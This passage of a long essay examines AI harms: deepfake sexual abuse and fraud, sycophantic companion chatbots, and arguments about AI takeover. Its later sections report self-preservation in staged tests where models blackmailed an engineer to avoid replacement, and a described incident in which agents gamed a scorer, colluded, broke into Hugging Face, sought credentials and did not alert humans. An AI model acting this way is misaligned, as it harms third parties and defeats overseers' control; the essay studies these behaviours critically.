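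The broader claim about distrust is harder to test. In Axios's *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Nate Persily of Stanford said that Americans rely less and less on elite institutions to sort truth from falsehood, and that AI "exacerbates that trend". That is plausible, but the decline began before deepfakes existed, and nobody has separated AI's contribution from other causes. In a March 2026 poll cited by FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 85% of Americans expected AI-generated content to spread misinformation about the midterms. Those expectations may come as much from warnings as from fakes. Chesney and Citron recognized that the liar's dividend grows as the public learns about deepfakes, so alarm about forged videos could have increased the harm.

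If distrust is the main damage, the forecasters who expected one decisive video were still wrong about how the damage would happen, because thousands of fakes, denials and news stories contribute to the loss of trust.

### Sexual images made without consent

Sexual abuse was the first use of deepfakes and remains one of the most common. In summer 2019, Ajder and colleagues counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, up from 7,964 seven months earlier, and 96% were pornographic. The share was also 96% in the earlier count, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*. Every person Ajder and colleagues identified in the videos on the five largest deepfake pornography sites was a woman. Four of those sites had more than 134 million views in total.

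The method probably affected that share. Deeptrace searched for sites devoted to deepfake pornography and counted almost everything on them. On YouTube it counted only channels that specialized in deepfakes, because an ordinary search returned too many videos about the subject. It could have missed political fakes on other channels and anything people shared privately. The census also didn't measure the damage videos did, and a single video that started a war would matter more than thousands of others. Still, a moderate undercount of political fakes would not change which use was more common.

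People were already making money from this abuse. One service charged $2.99 for a video, and the deepfake pornography sites carried advertising. In June 2019 an app called DeepNude offered to "undress" women in photographs and charged $50 to remove a large watermark from the results. Its creators withdrew it within days, after a journalist's criticism drew so many visitors that their servers failed. They then sold the business for $30,000 while other people kept distributing copies.

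By early 2026 users no longer needed a special app to make sexualized deepfakes. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X, and in late December 2025 people began asking it to undress women in photographs that others had posted. Grok posted the results as public replies. Atherton lists the case as involving both adults and minors but gives no count. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate does not show how many of the people pictured had consented.

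Most other evidence is reports of individual cases. At one school in Zacatecas, Mexico, someone reportedly made and sold sexual images of at least 400 minors. Such cases show how badly one offender can hurt a community, but not how common the abuse is.

### Impersonation as a business

In March 2019 the head of a British energy company sent $243,000 to a supplier in Hungary because he thought his German boss had phoned and told him to. His insurer said criminals had imitated the boss's voice with AI, but never released a recording to prove it.

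Atherton now calls deepfake fraud "a default business model". A typical scam starts with a social network advertisement in which a familiar person seems to recommend an investment or a medicine. Anyone who clicks reaches a salesperson or a fake website that asks for money. The scammers then track which versions get the most clicks, adjust the video, and run it again. They can also change the face for each country. According to Atherton's roundup for February to April 2026, they used the face of a well-known emergency doctor to sell a "miracle" cream in Albania, and the footballer Luka Modrić appeared in a similar fake in Croatia.

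Some reported losses are very large. Deepfake investment advertisements allegedly took 500 million kronor (roughly $50 million) from 5,000 people in Sweden. A pensioner in Ontario reportedly lost almost $1 million after seeing a fake of Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney. These figures come mainly from victims, police and news reports. Often nobody has examined the video to confirm that AI made it, and some victims might have fallen for a scam that didn't use a deepfake.

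Scams outnumbered both political and sexual deepfakes in Atherton's two most recent roundups. But Atherton warns that the groupings partly reflect what the database's editors chose to research. Entries can also differ in scale, from a single lost payment to thousands of victims.

### Who overlooked the common harms

Chesney and Citron, who gave the best-known warning about deepfakes in elections, also foresaw the more common abuses. They discussed harms to individuals before harms to elections, and predicted that most victims of fake sex videos would be women. They also described blackmail and false kidnapping claims supported by fake audio, a fraud that criminals have since reportedly carried out.

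Those abuses received less attention in public debate. Ajder told Tech Times (2019) that the debate was "all about the politics or fraud" and that many people were forgetting pornography, which was already hurting women. His company's report said that much media attention had focused on democracy and cyberattacks. Some journalists did cover the abuse. Vice reported that people were using deepfakes mainly to harass women, and Fortune (2019) described a thriving business in them. Nobody quoted here measured how much coverage each danger received, so the claim that the press neglected sexual abuse depends on the judgment of people who worked in the field.

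Lawmakers have acted on both political and pornographic deepfakes, which also suggests that fears for elections did not simply crowd out concern about other harms. California passed laws against both kinds in 2019. At least 29 states now restrict AI in campaign advertisements. Congress has not, but it did pass the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025 and made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Prosecutors have since used it against men in New Jersey and Texas.

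That law came more than seven years after the first deepfake forum, and many women and girls suffered in the meantime. Fear for elections does not explain the delay well, because until that law Congress had not made it a general federal crime to publish real intimate photographs without consent either.

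## Chatbot companions and flattery: a commercial harm without a villain

Unlike a harmful deepfake, which someone makes for a purpose, a companion chatbot may do harm even when its maker and its users both get what they wanted. Users enjoy talking to it for company and come back, and the maker earns money from their visits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research by an international group of experts, cites a survey of 404 regular users of such products. Their most common reasons for continuing were fun and curiosity about the technology.

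People use Character.AI, one of the best-known companion services, to talk to invented friends, romantic partners, therapists and fictional heroes. General assistants such as ChatGPT can also become companions, sometimes for people who first used them for work.

### How training on approval produces flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A sycophantic chatbot may praise poor work, agree with a false belief or encourage a reckless plan.

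Flattery can come from ordinary training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the company adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The ratings combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Suppose a man asks if he should leave his job to sell hand-painted umbrellas. One answer is that the idea is brilliant, and another is a question about how many umbrellas he has sold. If 60% of users would give the first answer a thumbs-up and 50% would do the same for the second, training on those clicks favors the praise. Over millions of conversations, this produces a model that flatters users, even though nobody at the company asked for that.

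Researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported in 2023 that people comparing answers sometimes preferred a persuasive answer that supported their mistaken belief to a correct one. The problem can therefore occur even when people choose carefully.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

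Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI trusted the users over the testers. Three days after the release began, it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it started restoring the older version. Users' approval had helped to create the flattery and had then made the update look like an improvement.

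OpenAI's safety tests that could block a release were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user", and the company missed a harm from a product that people liked. One would expect this if archetypes such as the villain distort threat models.

But OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and a month earlier four of them had published a study with MIT researchers on emotional dependence on ChatGPT. They did not yet have a test for these problems that could stop a release. That may reflect the influence of stories about villains, but malicious use is also easier to test for. A tester can submit a forbidden request and see whether the model refuses, whereas excessive agreement may become harmful only over weeks of conversation.

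### Deaths, lawsuits and a bankruptcy

The most serious allegations concern children. In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months in intense conversations with its chatbots, died by suicide. Other families brought similar cases, and in August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had guided their son toward suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations in November 2025. In January 2026 it agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether its product had caused those deaths.

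We can tell from conversation logs that a chatbot responded terribly to a child in distress, but not whether the child would have lived without it. We also can't tell from the number of lawsuits how common such deaths are. State attorneys general said in a court notice that Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). About 13 per 100,000 Americans aged 15 to 24 die by suicide each year. If the same rate applied to 20 million users, about 2,600 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbots had no effect. A few dozen additional deaths would be a disaster for the families but hard to detect in the statistics.

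Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reported that the company blamed high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put its debts at more than $50 million. The service kept running while the company looked for a buyer, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a license to its intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The bankruptcy suggests that lawsuits can make a companion business more expensive to run. It does not show that the product was dangerous, since a harmless product with high computing bills could also have failed.

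The attorneys general do describe something like a villain. They wrote that the company had marketed Character.AI as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks". If they are right, the company was reckless, but its reason for continuing would still have been commercial and would not have required any wish to hurt its users.

### Do companions make people lonely?

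In November 2026 Gallup published a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, according to Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. The researchers warned that they could not tell why. The companions might make people lonely, lonely people might seek them out, or something else, such as moving to a new town, might lead to both.

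Following the same people over time helps a little in working out the direction of influence. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year and found signs that chatbot use and loneliness influence each other. Using chatbots more for company predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected.

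*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept up intense use tended to spend less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people tended to have lower well-being, though both links were weak. The study measured in-person time and later well-being in the same survey, so it could not establish which came first.

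Experiments can do better than surveys if they randomly assign people to use a chatbot or not. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by MIT and OpenAI, is often cited as evidence of harm, but it had no group that used no chatbot. The researchers asked all 981 participants to talk to ChatGPT daily for four weeks and assigned them different voices and topics. People who talked for longer ended up lonelier and more dependent, but because they chose how long to talk, this finding has the same weakness as a survey. In a revised version of the paper, Fang and colleagues reported no significant effects from the assigned conditions.

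A much larger experiment in France did have a proper comparison. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked some participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, they also ate more meals alone, although they found the conversations pleasant. With 12,365 participants, the study could detect effects too small for most people to notice, so these changes may have been small. People told to confide in a chatbot may also react differently from people who want to.

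In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the rest for one day. Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the one-day group, but had no significant effect on mood or general well-being. Most participants mainly used ChatGPT to get things done, and some said that without it they took their questions to friends, relatives or colleagues. So an assistant may replace many small conversations with people even if nobody treats it as a friend.

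Other experiments found a benefit or no significant effect. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reported that people felt less lonely after talking to a companion, and tested this both in single sessions and over a week. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found no significant overall effect on loneliness or relationships. These results do not necessarily contradict the French one, because a conversation can make someone feel better that evening even if a month of such conversations leads them to socialize less.

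The French experiment is the best evidence that regular personal use can make adults lonelier on average. It does not show that companions harm most users, and it has little bearing on the deaths of teenagers, who were not in the study.

### Small effects on very many people

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate appeared in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, as *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* noted, so the calculation is:

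800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

This figure counts people who may be at risk, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. In American government surveys, more than 1% of adults report having made a suicide plan in the past year, so any product this popular would reach many people in danger.

The figure is also uncertain because OpenAI accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases. Suppose that only 0.1% of users were at risk, and that OpenAI's system caught 80% of them but also wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else. OpenAI would still report about 0.15%, and nearly half of the people it counted would not be at risk.

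To estimate harm, a forecaster needs to know how ChatGPT's answers change what people at risk do, which OpenAI's estimate does not cover. If the answers made matters worse for one in 1,000 of the 1.2 million, they would harm 1,200 people in a week, scattered across the world. If they also helped two in 1,000, ChatGPT would do more good than harm. Nobody could tell from the news which of these was happening.

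A similar calculation applies to the loneliness result. Suppose loneliness follows a bell curve and 10% of ChatGPT users are above some threshold for severe loneliness. If giving up AI lowered everyone's loneliness by the 0.10 standard deviations that Zhao and colleagues measured, the share above the threshold would fall to about 8.4%. Among 100 million users, that is 1.6 million fewer severely lonely people. Hardly any of them would have thought to blame a program they used for help with email. The real effect could be much smaller, since the participants were Americans willing to give up AI for $40 a week. But the calculation shows how a harm that is barely measurable in one person could matter a great deal in total.

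### Who foresaw it

In the 1960s, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum saw people become attached to his chatbot ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning users' statements back into questions. If someone wrote that they were unhappy, it might ask whether coming here would help them not to be unhappy. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. In a 1976 book, he wrote that brief contact with such a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

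Weizenbaum was also reacting to a real proposal. In 1966 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and two colleagues had suggested that a computer running a similar program could handle several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum thought some tasks, including therapy, require human understanding, and people should not give them to machines even if the machines seem to work. He warned about attachment and misplaced trust, but not about a company that profits from them.

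Fiction also anticipated part of this harm. In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a lonely man going through a divorce buys an operating system called Samantha and falls in love with it. Samantha means him no harm, and the company that sells the system hardly appears. He is badly hurt to learn that Samantha is talking to 8,316 other people and is in love with 641 of them. A forecaster who took *Her* as a guide in 2013 would have correctly expected ordinary adults to form deep attachments to a commercial product. The film is therefore evidence against the claim that fiction directs attention only to centralized, deliberate threats.

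The film is a worse guide to sycophancy. Samantha argues with the hero and finally leaves him, whereas a company that depends on repeat visits has reason to sell a companion that does neither. When OpenAI introduced the talking version of GPT-4o in May 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, used the film to advertise it by posting the single word "her". A year later, OpenAI found the model too flattering.

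By 2021 specialists had described most of the mechanism. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who worried about AI takeover, wrote that training on human approval could produce "sycophants", models that pursue approval instead of people's real interests. In her case, at least, fear of a hostile machine did not prevent her from seeing the milder danger. In December 2021, researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind published a list of 21 risks from language models. Two of these risks arise when users treat a chatbot as if it were human, since they might rely on it too much or confide things that make them easier to manipulate.

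These were two entries in a long list, and other influential documents gave companions even less space. The 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* left them out because it covered only deliberate misuse. For chatbots, the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act mainly proposed requiring them to tell people they were talking to a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discussed companions separately, and by then experts were including overreliance on AI in their rankings of risks.

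Vivid fears may have contributed to the earlier neglect, but a simpler explanation is that chatbots before 2022 were usually dull or incoherent after a few minutes, and far fewer people used them. A forecaster in 2021 could have understood exactly how a companion might harm someone and still have written little about it, because the total harm depended on how many people would soon want one.

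## The hostile machine: one AI in control, gradual loss of control, and the evidence so far

Few people had pictured the dangers of companion chatbots before millions were using them. By contrast, film audiences had watched hostile machines turn on people for decades before anyone built an AI system that could carry out a long plan. No machine has taken over the world. The evidence so far consists of arguments, laboratory tests and, since July 2026, one large real incident.

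### The takeover argument

In *The Terminator*, a soldier from the future says that a network of defense computers came to see all people as a threat and decided within a microsecond to exterminate them. The 1991 sequel adds a motive. When the network, Skynet, becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it starts a nuclear war to stop them. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), reports a fault that does not exist, learns that two astronauts plan to disconnect it, and kills all but one of the crew. It tells the survivor, "This mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it."

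HAL's explanation is close to an argument that researchers including Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell developed between about 2008 and 2019. The argument has three steps.

The first is a goal that is slightly wrong. Nobody can write down everything people care about, so engineers give a system a target they can measure, or train it on examples and hope that it learns what they meant. If the target is a factory's output, nothing in it protects the river next door unless somebody includes the river.

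The second step is that very different goals make the same subgoals useful. Suppose a program earns one point for each of the 1,000 crates it can pack this month, and there is a 10% chance that its owner will switch it off before it starts. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 900 points. If it first disables the switch, which takes as long as packing five crates, its expected score is 995. The same calculation would apply if the program sorted letters or searched for a cancer drug, and it doesn't require the program to fear death. Money, computing power and secrecy are also useful for almost any goal.

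This step depends on the program treating its target as settled. Russell and three colleagues showed in 2016 that a machine has a reason to keep its off switch if it is unsure what its owner wants. If its plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the owner and a 30% chance of doing 20 worth of damage, going ahead without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the owner knows which case is true and can stop a bad plan, the average rises to 0.7 × 10 = 7. One of the main disagreements about the argument is whether engineers can build that doubt into a powerful system and keep it there.

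The third step is a capability advantage. A crate-packing program that tries to prevent its own shutdown would be a nuisance rather than a catastrophe unless it could plan so much better than the people trying to stop it that it could defeat them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom added that such a system would do best to behave well until nobody could stop it, so good behavior in tests would be weak evidence of safety.

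Like the films, the argument involves a single agent with an aim and a decisive moment after which people can no longer recover. It doesn't require malice, self-awareness or a war, so HAL is a better guide to it than Skynet, although Agar and Vilaça chose Skynet as their example of a charismatic threat.

In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), Dejan Grba, an artist and scholar in Belgrade, argues that science fiction has shaped the whole field of existential risk studies. He thinks the genre makes some ideas attractive to scientists whether or not the ideas are valid, and he finds Bostrom's work full of its tropes. He objects that software with a fixed goal would not make domination its ultimate purpose, but he overlooks the second step, in which the software seeks control only as a means to its goal. He also complains that Bostrom describes what a superintelligence would do without explaining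 how one would arise. That complaint is more serious because the third step depends on one arising, though the complaint has lost some force as AI systems have become more capable.

Grba also criticizes Russell for worrying about people handing critical tasks to future machines they cannot control while saying nothing about the flawed systems that institutions already rely on. This version of the crowding-out claim is a fair criticism of one book, but it doesn't describe the field well, because safety researchers wrote several of the best-known accounts of gradual failure.

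### Losing control without a takeover

In "What failure looks like" (2019), Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that failure would probably not look like the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. He described two other ways failure could happen.

In the first, machine learning makes people much better at achieving what they can measure, but not what they want. For example, a police force can measure reported crimes, but an AI system may reduce that number by discouraging victims from coming forward. A company's AI raises profits on paper while the owners no longer really understand the business. For a while these systems do a lot of good, so nobody wants to turn them off. Eventually the audits and news reports that might expose the problem depend on similar systems, and people gradually lose control.

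Christiano's second way is closer to the films because it has a decisive moment, though no single machine is behind it. Training may happen to produce systems that seek influence, because performing well while people are watching helps a system gain influence. Such systems spread through the economy. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster disrupts normal life, many of the systems fail or stop cooperating at about the same time, and people cannot repair the damage.

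Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, went further in 2021 and looked beyond individual systems. In his main story, companies adopt AI tools to help managers, and the tools work so well that some firms automate management completely. Automated firms trade with each other faster than people can follow, and firms that keep human managers lose business. The network of companies keeps growing and uses up resources that people need to survive, such as farmland and clean water. Critch argued that this process does not depend on any single dangerous AI, because if almost any firm dropped out, a competitor would take its place.

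*Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit and five colleagues published in 2025, explains why people might lose their influence even if they kept their legal rights. Governments, markets and cultures serve human interests partly because they need humans. A state that depends on taxes from workers has to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI did most of the work, the state could collect its revenue from a few companies and would have less reason to listen to anyone else. Some oil-rich states already follow this pattern. Kulveit and his colleagues expect losses in one area to cause losses in others. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to change the laws that protect workers.

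The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh offered terms for this disagreement in a paper first posted in 2024. A decisive risk is an abrupt catastrophe, usually caused by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up as many smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption, weaken society until it collapses from a shock it could once have survived. The distinction is useful because the two risks have different warning signs. Someone watching for a decisive catastrophe would test the most capable models, but to detect an accumulative one they would also track things like public trust and how many power companies use the same software.

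These accounts have weaknesses too. Slow failures give people time to notice and respond, and an owner with an honest AI adviser could ask it whether things were going wrong. Critch and Kulveit would answer that noticing a problem is not enough when anyone who acts alone loses out, as with climate change. The accounts are also hard to test, because none includes a date and almost any bad news about AI can look like an early stage of gradual decline.

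Even so, Christiano's and Critch's articles count against the idea that Skynet kept specialists from seeing other risks. Both took AI takeover seriously, and the people who had thought hardest about it were also among the first to describe gradual loss of control. Their articles did appear five and seven years after *Superintelligence*, so the takeover scenario may have come first because it was more vivid. Fiction had described gradual loss of control much earlier. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground and depend on a machine that nobody fully understands any more, and they die when it breaks down.

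### The blackmail tests

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a safety report describing a staged test. The model worked as an assistant at an invented company and read emails showing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Nolan (2025) reported in *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* that the model often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer dropped the plan.

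Anthropic then tried similar scenarios on 16 models from several companies, and many of the others also resorted to blackmail. The Jerusalem Post noted that models behaved worse when they concluded the situation was real. In one version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in 55% of the runs in which its output described the events as real, and in 6.5% of those in which its output described them as a test.

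Of all the evidence, Anthropic's blackmail tests look most like HAL, with one machine responding ruthlessly to a threat to switch it off. But the researchers wrote the scenario that way, supplying the secret and the deadline and leaving the model few other ways to protect itself. The tests show that models would resort to blackmail under such pressure, which many people had doubted. They can't show how often such a situation would arise at a real company, and a model that sends a threatening email is still far from able to take over anything.

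According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on this evaluation. The score is less reassuring than it sounds, partly because Anthropic trained the first of those models, Haiku 4.5, and the slightly older Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that resembled the test (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing people, but in situations unlike its training it still misbehaved far more often than later, differently trained models. Models have also become better at recognizing tests. In some evaluations, Sonnet 4 inferred in less than 10% of cases that it was being tested, whereas its successor mentioned it in more than 80%, according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

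### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that each work through a task in many steps. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and data.

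The most detailed independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members to OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group. One of the three, Ajeya Cotra, had warned about sycophantic models in 2021. Over six days they studied more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

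Roughly 30 to 40% of the tasks in the test were unintentionally impossible. Agents that were stuck began looking for ways to cheat the automated scorer. Within hours they had worked out the answers they needed to submit for perfect scores, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had found the answers. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat this nonexistent check, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about it.

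METR examined 100 agents that joined the break-in during its busiest hour and found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it. That was the main motive for about 60 of them, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The Decoder, following OpenAI's first report, had earlier described the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions. Two-thirds of the agents also showed a broader interest in acquiring passwords or shared computing resources. The second step of the takeover argument predicts this behavior, which here arose from the trivial goal of passing a test.

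Nobody had put any of the agents in charge. One of them began coordinating the others and for a time sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Different coordinators emerged once the attack was under way. More than 90% of the agents already active on the board joined in. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some raised ethical doubts, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent's reasoning ended with "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a real researcher under false pretenses.

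The agents often tried to get past automated security checks but seldom reasoned about hiding from people. METR found only three to six that considered telling a human what was happening, and none of them did. Some gave the reason that reporting it was not their job.

Unlike HAL, though, several agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own runs, to gather information for the rest. Many of these agents believed they had already failed, so they had little to lose. The behavior is also consistent with the takeover argument, because that argument is about protecting a goal, and any one copy is expendable when hundreds share the same goal.

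METR's findings have limits. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on an OpenAI model to read most of them. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators. The investigation also left out a later episode in which agents broke into OpenAI's systems. The attack ended without anybody defeating it. Many agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

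### Teams in which nobody takes responsibility

The Hugging Face agents broke rules together. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that a team of agents can also do harm while every member follows its instructions. In one experiment, they asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000.

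The program could not meet both goals. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even with no false alarms, that would cost 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents would give up.

Agents working alone protected patients much better than teams of one manager and eight programmers did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams' detection rate for sepsis was about 59 percentage points lower, equivalent to missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and at most 5 points for two less capable ones.

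Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have studied since the 1960s in bystanders who each assume that someone else will call for help. The agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it was missing sick patients, or to fix the problem if they did notice. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the difference. Neither asking the agents to review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with permission to change anyone's work, and have the manager write down what safety required.

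In a second experiment, on a program that recommends news articles, teams again did worse, recommending more misinformation. But Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap of the five models, about 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility explained the difference less well. All the models came from one company, and the researchers had deliberately set the two goals against each other. The study is good evidence that testing a model alone can mislead us about how a team of its copies will behave, but it is only slightly relevant to whether a whole society could lose control in the way Critch or Kulveit describes.

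The agents' remark that reporting the Hugging Face attack was not their job sounds like the same problem on a larger scale, although METR did not test for it.

| Feature of the film plot | Blackmail tests | Hugging Face attack | Agent teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single machine | Yes | No, about 700 agents with several coordinators | No, nine agents |
| Resists shutdown | Yes | Not a main motive, and some agents gave up their own runs | No |
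| Wants to hurt people | No, the threat was a means | No | No |
| Disobeys its makers | Yes, in some versions | Yes | No |
| One decisive moment | Only the deadline in the script | No, it grew over several days | No |

The evidence fits the takeover argument better than it fits the films, since wrong goals and useful subgoals both appeared without malice. But the argument usually involves a single agent, which matches only the case that researchers scripted. A 2025 report from the Cooperative AI Foundation had already listed collusion between AI systems as a danger, so the Hugging Face attack could have been imagined beforehand.

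### Did the stories teach the machines?

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, including stories about machines that turn on people. *Self-fulfilling misalignment* is the idea that a model trained on such text learns how an AI is expected to behave and then behaves that way. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout, drew attention to the idea in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025).

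The proposed mechanism is that a model continues a text in the way its training makes most likely. If the text describes an AI assistant that has just learned it will be switched off, the most likely continuation may be the one familiar from the films. Models can pick up facts about themselves from training text. Transformer describes a model trained on statements that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent makes Pangolin. When researchers told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

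Turner has noticed that the misbehavior of current models closely matches what people wrote about beforehand. He sees three possible reasons: the writers were right, researchers find only the behavior they look for, or the writing caused the behavior. In the second case, an archetype would have shaped the tests, and the blackmail scenario, which echoes HAL, may be an example.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct experiment, reported in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained several small language models from scratch on nearly the same text and gave them thousands of dilemmas, each with one acceptable and one harmful choice. A model trained on ordinary web text made the harmful choice 45% of the time. When they removed most discussion of AI from the training text, including material about villains such as HAL, the figure fell to 31%.

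Their other results support the idea less. Adding many documents about misbehaving AI raised the figure only from 45% to 51%, and made no difference on questions about topics the documents did not cover. After further training to turn the models into assistants, the model trained on the extra bad examples behaved better than the ordinary one, perhaps because it had learned to recognize what to avoid. Bad examples did have a lasting effect when the researchers added them late in training. Adding documents about AI behaving well had by far the largest effect, cutting harmful choices to 9%.

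None of this evidence isolates the effect of fiction. The filter also removed news and technical writing about AI, and the added documents included research papers and lectures as well as stories. In the clearest case from a real product, the source was a study of deception rather than fiction. During training, Claude 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from transcripts that Anthropic researchers had published in that study.

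Kutasov and colleagues blame fiction, at least in part. They think Claude treated the blackmail test as the start of a dramatic story and "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the researchers gave the AI in the scenario a different name, as if it were playing a different AI. Training a model on documents about Anthropic's principles, together with stories about admirable AIs, reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

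That shows good stories can help, but not that bad ones caused the problem. A small set of conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas also worked very well. Kutasov and colleagues put most of the blame on a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations and had hardly covered models acting on their own. Some press coverage left out this gap. The Jerusalem Post, for example, reported that Anthropic traced the behavior to internet text and fictional portrayals of AI.

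Tice and colleagues had less success with friendly fiction. They added a kind AI companion to old novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*, but the rewritten novels worked much less well than documents about AIs facing serious choices. This result may be compatible with Anthropic's, because Anthropic used larger models and wrote its stories to illustrate specific principles.

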